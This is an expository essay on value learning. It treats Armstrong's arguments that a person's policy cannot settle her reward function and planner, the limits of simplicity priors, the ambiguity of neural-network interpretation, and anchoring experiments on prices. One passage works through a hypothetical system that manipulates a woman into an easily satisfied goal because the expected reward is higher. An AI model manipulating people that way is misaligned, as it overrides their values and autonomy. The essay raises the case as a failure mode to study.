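# Learning a Person's Values from Behaviour Alone or from Their Internal Decision Models

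## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is the problem of building a system that works out what a person values and then acts on it. Such systems usually learn from behaviour, meaning what people buy, choose, say and avoid. But behaviour might not provide enough information. Suppose two people, Ruth and Paul, would always offer the same price as each other for a chocolate bar, whatever the bar and the conditions. For one bar, both offer two pounds to a polite seller and one pound fifty to a rude one. Ruth offers the rude seller less because she counts the unpleasant exchange as part of what she is paying for. Paul cares only about the chocolate, but rudeness puts him in a bad mood, which makes him expect the chocolate to taste worse than it does.

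Suppose a system does their shopping and can spend a little extra to deal only with polite sellers. Ruth would be getting something she wants, but Paul would be paying for something he doesn't care about. Only the reasoning behind their prices gives the system grounds for treating them differently. In a series of 2018 posts, Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked whether a system may use people's reasoning in this way. One of the posts, *Three anchorings*, also includes a rude chocolate seller. Armstrong expected people to pay such a seller less, and to disagree about whether the lower price was a bias.

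### Values, planners and biases

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a value learner as an AI system that learns human values and then tries to act according to them. Sotala argues that nobody has a satisfactory definition of those values. The nearest thing is the economist's notion of preference, a function from the state of the person and the world to a choice. It treats the person as a black box, which is useful to economists because they can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. But in a test that psychologists give to small children, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that she will get the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway, so their choice, taken at face value, is a preference for two treats over five.

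To explain what went wrong there, we have to separate what the child wants from how she goes about getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the terms we need. Let S be the set of situations and A the set of actions. A *policy* π: S → A maps every situation a person could face to what she would do in it. A *reward function* R: S × A → [−1, 1] represents what she wants by giving every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π, and it contains all her good sense and all her errors. A *bias* here is a systematic fault in the planner. The child's reward function ranks five treats above two, and her planner includes a bias towards the bigger tray.

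Ruth and Paul then have different reward functions and different planners, and the differences cancel out:

p_Ruth(R_Ruth) = π = p_Paul(R_Paul)

An observer who knows a person's policy π still doesn't know the reward function or the planner that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the policy alone does not determine this pair, and that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. A value learner therefore cannot work out from observation alone what counts as a value or a bias. It needs an assumption about this, called a *normative assumption*.

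People ordinarily use the words "bias" and "preference" more loosely than this suggests. In *What are biases, anyway?* (2021), Armstrong noted that people apply "bias" to objects of very different mathematical kinds. He also distinguished revealed preferences, which we infer from a person's actions by assuming she is fully rational, from stated preferences, which we infer from her words by assuming they are accurate. He distinguished both from preferences as judgements in the person's own mind.

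Internal models matter for those judgements. An *internal model* is a representation of a situation, oneself or another person that a decision procedure uses to produce its output. An agent's *self-model* is its internal model of its own values and behaviour. Armstrong warned in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* that "model" may be too grand a word, since people often call up only a fragment ("he's being silly") and drop it a moment later. Some fragments rank one thing above another, such as the thought that starting a paper trail is wiser than relying on oral instructions. Such a judgement, made within the person's own model, is a *proto-preference*. Armstrong's later research agenda instead uses the term "partial preferences", which *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes as simple statements that A is better than B, tied to the model the person was using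 at the time.

### When two procedures count as the same

The principle that stands in the way of telling Ruth from Paul is *algorithmic equivalence*. Armstrong stated it in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: algorithmic noise*, a post of 28 February 2018, as the rule that two algorithms with the same input-output map should count as the same algorithm, and announced at once that he would violate it. Formally, A and B are equivalent, written A ~ B, when

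A(x) = B(x) for every input x.

Now let F be a method of inferring values, which takes a decision procedure and returns a reward function. The method is *extensional* when

A ~ B implies F(A) = F(B).

An extensional method can work from the policy alone, since nothing else about the procedure affects the answer. So if an extensional method returns different values for Ruth and Paul, the two would act differently in at least one situation.

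Speech is behaviour too, so "every input" includes every question anyone could ask, and two fully equivalent people must give the same answers. If Ruth would explain her lower offer by the seller's manners and Paul would blame his mood, they are not equivalent, even if their prices agree. A reader of the February post raised roughly this objection, arguing that inner differences between people would always show up in behaviour, given the right inputs. Armstrong replied that these differences are much harder to detect when the algorithm is messy. His practical aim was to learn more from behaviour, brain structure and brain scans together than from behaviour alone, even if a vastly more capable system could learn it all from behaviour.

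Between computer programs, exact equivalence is easy to come by. Here are two that sort a list of numbers:

```
quicksort(list):
    if list has at most one item: return list
    p    = the first item
    low  = the other items that are no greater than p
    high = the other items that are greater than p
    return quicksort(low) + [p] + quicksort(high)

mergesort(list):
    if list has at most one item: return list
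    left, right = the two halves of list
    return merge(mergesort(left), mergesort(right))
```

The helper "merge" joins two sorted lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Suppose both programs receive the list 3, 1, 4, 2. Quicksort picks out the 3, puts 1 and 2 on one side and 4 on the other, and sorts each side. Mergesort cuts the list in the middle, sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then merges them. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs match for every other list of numbers. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs, and not the running time, cannot tell which program is running, even though only mergesort produces the list 1, 3 as an intermediate step.

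Armstrong's name for the principle can mislead computer scientists, who normally call quicksort and mergesort different algorithms for the same function. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, uses this pair to distinguish programs, algorithms and functions, since many programs can express one algorithm and many algorithms can compute one function. Armstrong's relation is sameness of function, the coarsest of the three levels. It is well defined, but Yanofsky points out that no general procedure can decide whether it holds between two programs. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) uses the phrase "algorithmic equivalence" for a finer relation, meant to capture when two programs express the same algorithm. Saying that Ruth and Paul run different algorithms therefore fits normal usage, but it is contentious whether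 that difference bears on what they value.

Computer scientists have no agreed account of when two algorithms are the same, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise relation captures it. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, and the other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 6 and 20, the first divides 20 by 6 and gets the remainder 2, which divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 2. The second goes from 20 to 14 to 8 to 2 by subtracting sixes, then from 6 to 4 to 2 by subtracting twos. Whether these are one algorithm or two is debatable. The difference disappears on a very simple machine, which would naturally carry out division by repeated subtraction. A value learner that looks inside a person must also choose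 a level of description, because what counts as a step or a model depends partly on that level.

### Three levels of access

Armstrong's 2020 post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access that a value learner can have. It borrows from system identification, the engineering discipline of modelling systems from measurements. With *black-box* access, the learner knows only inputs and outputs; complete black-box access amounts to knowing the policy. With *white-box* access, the learner also knows the algorithm, including its parts and how they feed into each other. With *structured white-box* access, Armstrong's own term, the learner also knows what each part means, so the parts can be labelled "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A commenter compared the three levels to a program one can only run, its source code with every name replaced by a random string,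 and its source code with sensible names.

Full access to one level gives full knowledge of that level but leaves several candidates for the next. In going from black box to white box, for example, adding machinery that does nothing always gives a different algorithm with the same behaviour. Candidates can also differ in more substantial ways. Quantum mechanics had two very different formulations, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, before physicists showed that they were equivalent. Engineers choose a candidate that serves their purpose, or fix a class of models in advance. Others choose the simplest candidate, and Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for going from black box to white box.

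He thinks it fails for the next one. If the "beliefs" and "preferences" tags on the diagram are swapped, the arrows still fit. One can also reduce both of those boxes to components that only pass information along and assign everything else to the action selector, which gives an even simpler but useless description. Ruling out such readings requires assumptions about what the tags mean, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Those assumptions have to come from outside the observations, since in Armstrong's words "observations can only get you as far as white-box knowledge". The same commenter asked what happens if no part of the algorithm corresponds to preferences, and "preferences" is only a way in which onlookers interpret the whole. The reply accepted that it is a way of interpreting the robot, just as people interpret each other, but expressed hope that with a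 good enough definition it might still prove a natural one.

Researchers can count the candidate interpretations of a small neural network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They had full white-box access, meaning they could see every connection. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR without error when run on their own. On average, the neurons in each sub-network could be labelled as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) in about 536 ways that fitted their activity. None of the networks they tested, across several sizes, had only one interpretation. Networks trained on several functions at once allowed fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions, which gives some support to Armstrong's view that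 further constraints reduce the number of candidates.

A toy network could be a special case, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models on two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Overwriting twelve selected neurons with their activity from the first-step question often made a model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Yavuz compared the models' scores for the two answers but did not check what the models would go on to write, and such alternatives were less common where a model was confident. In another experiment, switching off twelve neurons cut a model's margin for the right answer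 on capital-city questions by 27 per cent, but giving those neurons their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The drop was therefore not evidence for a label such as "knowledge of Paris".

Armstrong thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to each other. They watch what others do and already have a theory of other minds, which lets them infer that a speaker who freezes on stage is probably afraid.

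### Three routes to a person's internal models

That shared theory is Armstrong's reason for optimism. People very often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests to him that they have similar internal models. A value learner might use those models to get the normative assumptions it needs. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: algorithmic noise* appeared on 28 February 2018 together with a sequel, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: self-modelling*. *Three anchorings: number, attitude, and taste* followed on 10 July. There he conceded that using internal models breaks algorithmic equivalence, extensionality, and some version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* appeared on 17 July, and its companion, *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, works through examples.

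Part I lists three routes to the models:

- direct access to the internal model;
- regret and surprise, which show where the model's expectations and the actual outcome came apart;
- privileged output, meaning that certain statements, made in certain circumstances, count as more or less true reports of the internal model.

Armstrong claims that only direct access breaks algorithmic equivalence, because two algorithms with identical outputs can use different models. The definition of an extensional method supports him on the other two sources of evidence, regret and sincere statements. Regret, so far as a value learner can observe it, is a pattern in what a person does and says, and a sincere statement is also an output. Two people with the same policy show the same regret and make the same statements in the same situations, so a method that relies on either must return the same values for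 both and could not tell a fully equivalent Ruth and Paul apart.

This holds only once somebody has specified which behaviours count as regret and which situations lead people to tell the truth. Armstrong expected people to rely on introspection and their own internal models to decide this. In his example, one would sooner believe a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer than a worker with an insecure job speaking on a stage in front of the whole office.

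## One policy, many possible values

Ruth's and Paul's planners and reward functions are two of many possible explanations of one policy. In a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. They made the problem as easy as they could for the value learner by giving it the person's complete policy π and a full description of how the world responds to her actions. The learner can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing.

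A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π when p(R) = π. Theorem 1 states that compatibility puts no limit on R:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives; then p(R) = π. (The theorem has a second half, which is true by definition: if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so.)

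This may look like a cheat, because nobody believes that people's actions have no connection with what they want. But that is a belief about planners, and it isn't part of the policy. We can see this by asking how probable the policy would be if the person had reward function R:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability of planner p before the learner has observed anything. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

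Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the best course of action nor the person's ranking of outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. Some others disappear if the learner can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But the ambiguity in Theorem 1 can remain however many environments the learner observes, because the policy already specifies behaviour in all of them.

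### Three extreme explanations of one buyer

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build. Suppose there are only two states, a polite seller and a rude one, and two actions, offering £2 and offering £1.50. The policy that Ruth and Paul share is then

π(polite) = £2, π(rude) = £1.50.

The *indifferent planner* p_π from the proof returns π for every reward function, so we can give it a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this explanation, the buyer makes these offers without wanting anything.

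The *greedy planner* p_g picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. We pair it with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the buyer in fact does and 0 to everything else. The *anti-greedy planner* −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and we pair it with −R_π. The reward functions look like this:

| Seller and offer | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|
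| Polite, £2 (actual offer) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Polite, £1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude, £2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude, £1.50 (actual offer) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The greedy planner chooses the offer with the higher reward. It offers the polite seller £2 and the rude seller £1.50, because each of those offers has a reward of 1 and the alternative has a reward of 0. The anti-greedy planner chooses the lower reward, so it picks −1 over 0 and makes the same two offers. The indifferent planner also makes these offers, but it ignores its rewards, which are all 0. Armstrong describes the three explanations in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*: we are always fully rational, we are always fully anti-rational, or we don't prefer anything to anything.

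A system that shopped for this buyer would behave very differently under each of these rewards. With zero reward, it could do anything. With R_π, it would copy her offers exactly, and since she scores 1 with either seller, it would have no reason to spend extra to find a polite one. With −R_π, it would offer the polite seller £1.50 and the rude one £2, the reverse of what she does. None of the three rewards distinguishes Ruth from Paul, because we built them all from the policy alone.

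How badly could a learner do if it had to act without knowing which reward function is right? The usual measure is *regret*, which here means lost reward and has nothing to do with the feeling. If V^π_R is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*_R is the most that any policy can expect, then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for learners that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the learner follows,

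max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R).

So whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the learner must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1. If it commits to one option, that option may be worth −1 and the other 1, which gives the maximum regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other policy can guarantee less.

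This part of the paper may not be new to specialists. In a report published by NIPS (2018), now abbreviated NeurIPS, one referee objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this result, with corruption of the signal in place of the planner. The referee thought the paper's real contribution was its result about simplicity.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

People usually prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same facts. In the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong recalls that he first thought choosing the simplest might pick out the right pair. The paper measures the simplicity of an object x by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x), the length of the shortest program, in some chosen language, that prints a description of x.

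Take any compatible pair (p, R), however sensible. A short program can apply p to R and get π. A few more lines turn π into the indifferent planner ("ignore the input and return π") and add the zero reward. Others turn π into R_π ("return 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0") and attach the greedy planner, which only needs a loop that looks for the largest number. Two minus signs then give the anti-greedy pair. If c is the length of the longest of these conversions, then for each of the three degenerate pairs

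K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always within c of the minimum.

The exact opposite of a sensible explanation also fits the behaviour and is about equally simple. For any planner p, define −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is, and their complexities differ by at most c. Suppose the sensible explanation of Ruth's behaviour is that she likes chocolate and courtesy and is fairly good at getting them. The opposite explanation is that she dislikes both and is terrible at avoiding them, in a way that leads to the same offers. A programmer can write the opposite explanation by replacing "largest" with "smallest" in the planner and flipping the signs of the rewards, which hardly changes the program's length.

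All this depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions are short. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

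The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If c is 3 bits, each degenerate pair has at least an eighth of the probability of the simplest pair. If c is 100 bits, that guaranteed minimum is close to zero. The same referee raised a version of this worry about the draft, noting that the number of pairs in the "simplest" group grows exponentially with the constant, and asked for an upper limit on the constant. The published version defines a reasonable language as one whose constant is "intuitively low enough", but gives no figure.

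Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add running time to the measure. This doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. It doesn't rule out the other two either if planners may read the reward function's program instead of only querying it. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one half that is almost trivial. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but still allows mixtures, such as a buyer who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

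Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's account in a series on value learning, noted that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. Machine learning usually favours simplicity through regularisation, which penalises a model for complexity during training. Shah thought the proof suggested a similar result for regularisation but did not establish one.

### Is the sensible explanation complicated?

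The degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity, but if the sensible pair were even simpler, a preference for simplicity might still lead to it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that any "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They present this as a conjecture, and their argument for it is mostly informal.

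They start from how much information a reasonable pair has to contain. Anyone who has the pair can calculate the person's regret in every situation, so the pair has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what people pay, for which goods, and for which people. For the degenerate pairs the regret is trivial to calculate. It is zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair, because the buyer gets −1 when she could have had 0. Judging whether somebody is being irrational may be very hard to write down as an algorithm, as many social skills are, even though it feels easy.

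It might still be possible to calculate all those figures from the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of rationality depend on who is judging and when. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of survey questions can alter what people say about their own values. Which pair counts as reasonable therefore depends on the judge as well as on the person being judged. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one, and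 they call this indicative but not a proof.

This argument has a gap. Human behaviour is enormously complex, so a pair can be enormously complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. Ruth's brain might contain something like a reward function and something like a planner, and the shortest program for her behaviour might simulate both. Each degenerate pair contains her policy, so its shortest program would also have to simulate both, and then add a little more. The sensible pair would then be slightly simpler than all three degenerate pairs, and the proof about those pairs does not rule this out.

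The best reply relies on the regret figures. A reasonable pair determines both what Ruth does and how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. The pair can be about as short as the policy only if some short program calculates those shortfalls from the policy, and nobody has found one. The referee first identified this as the key unjustified assumption in the draft, but then found the paper's explanation convincing and raised its score. I would not call the argument a proof, and the paper doesn't either. But the lack of a proof matters less than it seems to, because even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all, its exact opposite is at most c bits longer. Which of the two is shorter may depend on whether the language has a shorter word for "largest" or for "smallest", which has nothing to do with Ruth.

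Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead to vastly different outcomes once a machine starts to maximise them. This is Armstrong's answer, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, to the objection that the argument proves too much, since physicists also face rival theories that make identical predictions and simplicity serves them well enough. He illustrates the difference with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could separate this theory from Einstein's, but an engineer could use either one because their predictions are the same.

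Even a reward function that a system considers unlikely can lead it to manipulate a person, as another appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann explains. A person's policy covers every situation, including those in which somebody has manipulated her. Suppose a system could manipulate a woman into pursuing a goal that is very easy to satisfy. It assigns a 1 per cent probability to her then truly valuing that goal, and 99 per cent to her values staying the same. If it leaves her alone, she gets a total reward of 10 either way. If it manipulates her, she gets 500 if her values change and 7 if they don't. The expected total from manipulation is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 7 = 11.93, which is more than 10, so the system manipulates her.

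### What kind of assumption the theorem calls for

Theorem 1 doesn't require a value learner's normative assumption to be about what happens inside the person. Let g be any rule that takes a policy and returns a reward function. For example, the rule "treat everything she does as exactly what she wants" returns R_π. Adopting g is a normative assumption, but g is still an extensional method because it uses only the policy. So the theorem isn't an argument against learning values from behaviour plus a normative assumption, and it can't by itself justify breaking algorithmic equivalence.

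The paper's example assumption concerns internals, since it involves inferring a poker player's values from the steps of her algorithm. But *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists examining the planner's internal structure as only one way around the result. Another is to make weaker assumptions about people's mistakes than the usual assumption that they choose the best option with some random noise.

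In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) present a method that infers rewards from behaviour without any access to internals. They cite the theorem and respond by giving the learner, for each training task, some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the system condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The behaviour can be clumsy, or even a gesture. The method came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

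The labels supply information about rewards that the policy lacks, but this works only if somebody knows the true rewards during training and the system later sees the same kind of behaviour. A designer can specify the reward for a robot task, but nobody has comparable labels for everything a person values. The method also can't distinguish Ruth from Paul. Suppose a polite exchange is worth 0.4 to Ruth and nothing to Paul, and that their types are equally common in the training data. A system trained to minimise squared error would estimate 0.2 for both, which is the best available guess but wrong in each case.

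Schwarzer and colleagues recount that Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that assuming the wrong model of behaviour almost always produces the wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues (2023) found that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. These results make the theorem more pressing in practice, because a learner needs an assumption that is close to the truth in the right ways.

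Recent work mostly makes such assumptions openly. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that the player whose rewards it infers is boundedly rational, and sets aside "the trivial case" of a player who acts independently of her reward, which is the indifferent planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. It examines which actions remain possible given what the observer doesn't know, rather than trying to find the one correct model. That can be enough to predict an agent, but a system that acts on someone's behalf still has to choose among the reward functions.

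*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observations from sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that what a learner infers will carry over to new environments, even if the reward function remains partly unknown. But the proof comes from research on learning from expert demonstrations. If the planner could be anything, the degenerate pairs would still fit the behaviour in every environment observed.

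In the discussion below Armstrong's reposted account, one commenter thought that a learner would need only a few obvious constraints. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to reject the anti-rational explanations. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But a great many wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and he thought that excluding them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The sandwich example also doesn't rule out R_π, since making the sandwich is what the commenter did.

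Another commenter suggested requiring that the planner be quick to compute and much better than chance at achieving its goal, but then noticed that this would tend to pick out intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, instead of what people ultimately want. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong treats the amount of supervision or assumption as the key open question.

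Even white-box access can leave several accounts of an agent's values open. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent H that presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. H's program fits three accounts. H may value pressing button 0, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery. H may value pressing button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button H enjoys pressing, in which case H is always rational.

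A reader replied that the framework doesn't apply to H, any more than it applies to a retractable pen. Armstrong answered that many human values, especially those we haven't examined much, are like H in that considerations sway them and we aren't sure whether those considerations have anything to do with what we value.

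## A buyer swayed by a random number

A random number heard before a purchase can change what a buyer offers to pay, though hardly anyone thinks it has anything to do with what she values. Psychologists call this pull towards an earlier number *anchoring*. In a famous 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, even though everyone could see that the wheel was random.

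### Prices and social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, applied the same method to prices. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then said the most they would pay for each one.

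A random device decided which of the two answers would count. If the second counted, the experimenters drew a price at random, and the student bought the product at that price only if her stated maximum was high enough. This gave her a reason to be honest, because overstating her maximum could make her pay too much and understating it could make her miss a bargain. The table compares the 20% of students with the lowest digits to the 20% with the highest.

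| Product | Average maximum, lowest digits | Average maximum, highest digits | Correlation between digits and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

The digits changed how much the students would pay but hardly affected which products they preferred. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

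Other researchers have had mixed success repeating this. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, gave students at UCLA random numbers from a computer. When 79 of them named the lowest price at which they would sell each of six products, the correlations with the random number ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only the one for a financial calculator was statistically significant. When another 78 students named the most they would pay, all the correlations were close to zero, and students with the highest numbers offered less for the calculator than students with the lowest. The researchers found no anchoring when they asked about lotteries.

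One possible reason is that a computer's number looks more obviously random than a social security number. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, report that 34 per cent of participants in one earlier experiment, and 15 per cent in another, thought their social security number was informative. They therefore gave some students anchors from their social security numbers and others anchors from a deck of numbered cards. They also varied whether the task took place in a classroom or a laboratory, and whether it was presented as a lesson or an experiment. None of these changes made a significant difference. Each extra dollar on the anchor still raised the average price by 19 cents in one experiment and 23 cents in another, a weaker effect than in the original study.

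*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on all kinds of judgements and puts the average effect of anchoring at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The effect appears to be smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have something to gain from answering well. Both conditions applied to the business students, so their result is less certain than anchoring in general.

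*Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) reports an online experiment that tested whether people follow random numbers only when they mistake them for useful information. The researchers told some participants more about where the anchor came from, expecting this to weaken anchoring, but it made anchoring stronger.

### The toy buyer

Whatever the explanation, a value learner that meets a buyer like this has to decide what her prices reveal about her values. Armstrong's toy buyer in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* gives the random number n a quarter of the weight:

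price = ¾V + ¼n

Here V is her valuation of the product, which doesn't depend on n. If V = 20 and n = 80, she offers 15 + 20 = $35. If n = 8, she offers 15 + 2 = $17. A system that treats each offer as her valuation will conclude that the same product is worth $35 to her on one occasion and $17 on another. But if it knows the formula and treats the influence of n as an error, it can subtract a quarter of n from each offer and multiply the result by 4/3, which gives $20 both times.

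A quarter is a reasonable weight. Yoon and colleagues measured 19 and 23 cents per dollar. In the original experiment, prices rose by roughly 27 cents per dollar, averaged over the six products, assuming the lowest and highest digits averaged about 10 and 90.

A fixed weight is less realistic. The toy buyer would offer $23.75 for a $5 pen after seeing the number 80, but Yoon and colleagues found that anchoring is stronger when the anchors fall among the prices that people would offer anyway. The weight may also depend on how unsure she is. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* separates the pull of the anchor from *noise*, a person's uncertainty about the answer, which increases the anchor's effect. In 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring grew as the quantities became larger and harder to judge. A system that always subtracted a quarter of n would therefore correct some prices too much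 and others too little.

In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 132 people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. People who had seen no anchor asked for 44 cents on average, while those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60. Any weighted average of 44 and 50 lies between the two, so the formula can't produce 60 with any choice of weight.

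Ariely and colleagues also doubt that people have anything like V before somebody asks them for a price. They imagine a student whose digits are 25 and who thinks anything from $5 to $30 is reasonable for an ordinary bottle of wine. Since $25 falls within her range, she might agree or refuse to pay it for no particular reason. If she agrees, she will name a maximum of at least $25 to stay consistent with that answer. If this is how people set prices, removing the effect of the anchor leaves the value learner with a range of prices and no fact about which of them is hers. It would do better to rely on her ranking of the products, which the digits hardly affected.

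### Four wirings

Armstrong sets these doubts aside and looks at how the buyer arrives at V. She has three modules. One estimates how much she needs the product, another registers how she feels on seeing it, and the third compares it with similar goods. Each returns a number, and V is their average. He then draws four diagrams, a to d, of how n might enter the calculation. In a and b, n goes into need and similarity, and he thinks this shows that anchoring is a bias. In d, n goes into emotion, which he takes as weak evidence that anchoring is not a bias. He regards c as neutral. A diagram in which n bypasses all three modules and enters only at the final step would be just as uninformative.

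Buyers with different wirings can offer exactly the same prices. Suppose that, without any anchor, the modules would put the product at 16 for need, 24 for emotion and 20 for similarity, so that V = 20. Let each module return three-quarters of its figure, and let the module that receives n add three-quarters of n. The price is the average of the three results. If n = 80, the module that receives it adds 60:

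| Where the number enters | Need | Emotion | Similarity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 72 | 18 | 15 | 35 |
| Emotion | 12 | 78 | 15 | 35 |
| Similarity | 12 | 18 | 75 | 35 |
| Final step | 12 | 18 | 15 | 15 + 20 = 35 |

If n = 8, all four buyers offer $17. The prices agree for every product and every number, because

(¾Need + ¾Emotion + ¾Similarity + ¾n) / 3 = ¾V + ¼n

and the sum is the same whichever module adds the ¾n. If products and numbers are the only inputs, the four buyers have the same policy, and an extensional method must give them all the same values.

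Armstrong treats them differently because a random number has no bearing on how much somebody needs a keyboard or on what similar keyboards are worth. If it changes the buyer's estimate of either, it has introduced an error. We would, however, expect a scream to affect a buyer's emotions, and a number might conceivably do so too. If people enjoyed naming prices close to numbers they had just heard, the number would have to enter through the emotion module.

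However, something can affect a buyer's choice through her emotions without being one of her values. One reader asked whether Armstrong was saying that the buyer's true values are the output of the emotion module and that everything else is how she pursues them. Armstrong replied that this didn't seem right, because the module stands only for short-term feelings. Paul, the chocolate buyer, expects worse chocolate when he's in a bad mood. The seller's rudeness therefore affects his price through his feelings, even though he doesn't care about the seller's manners.

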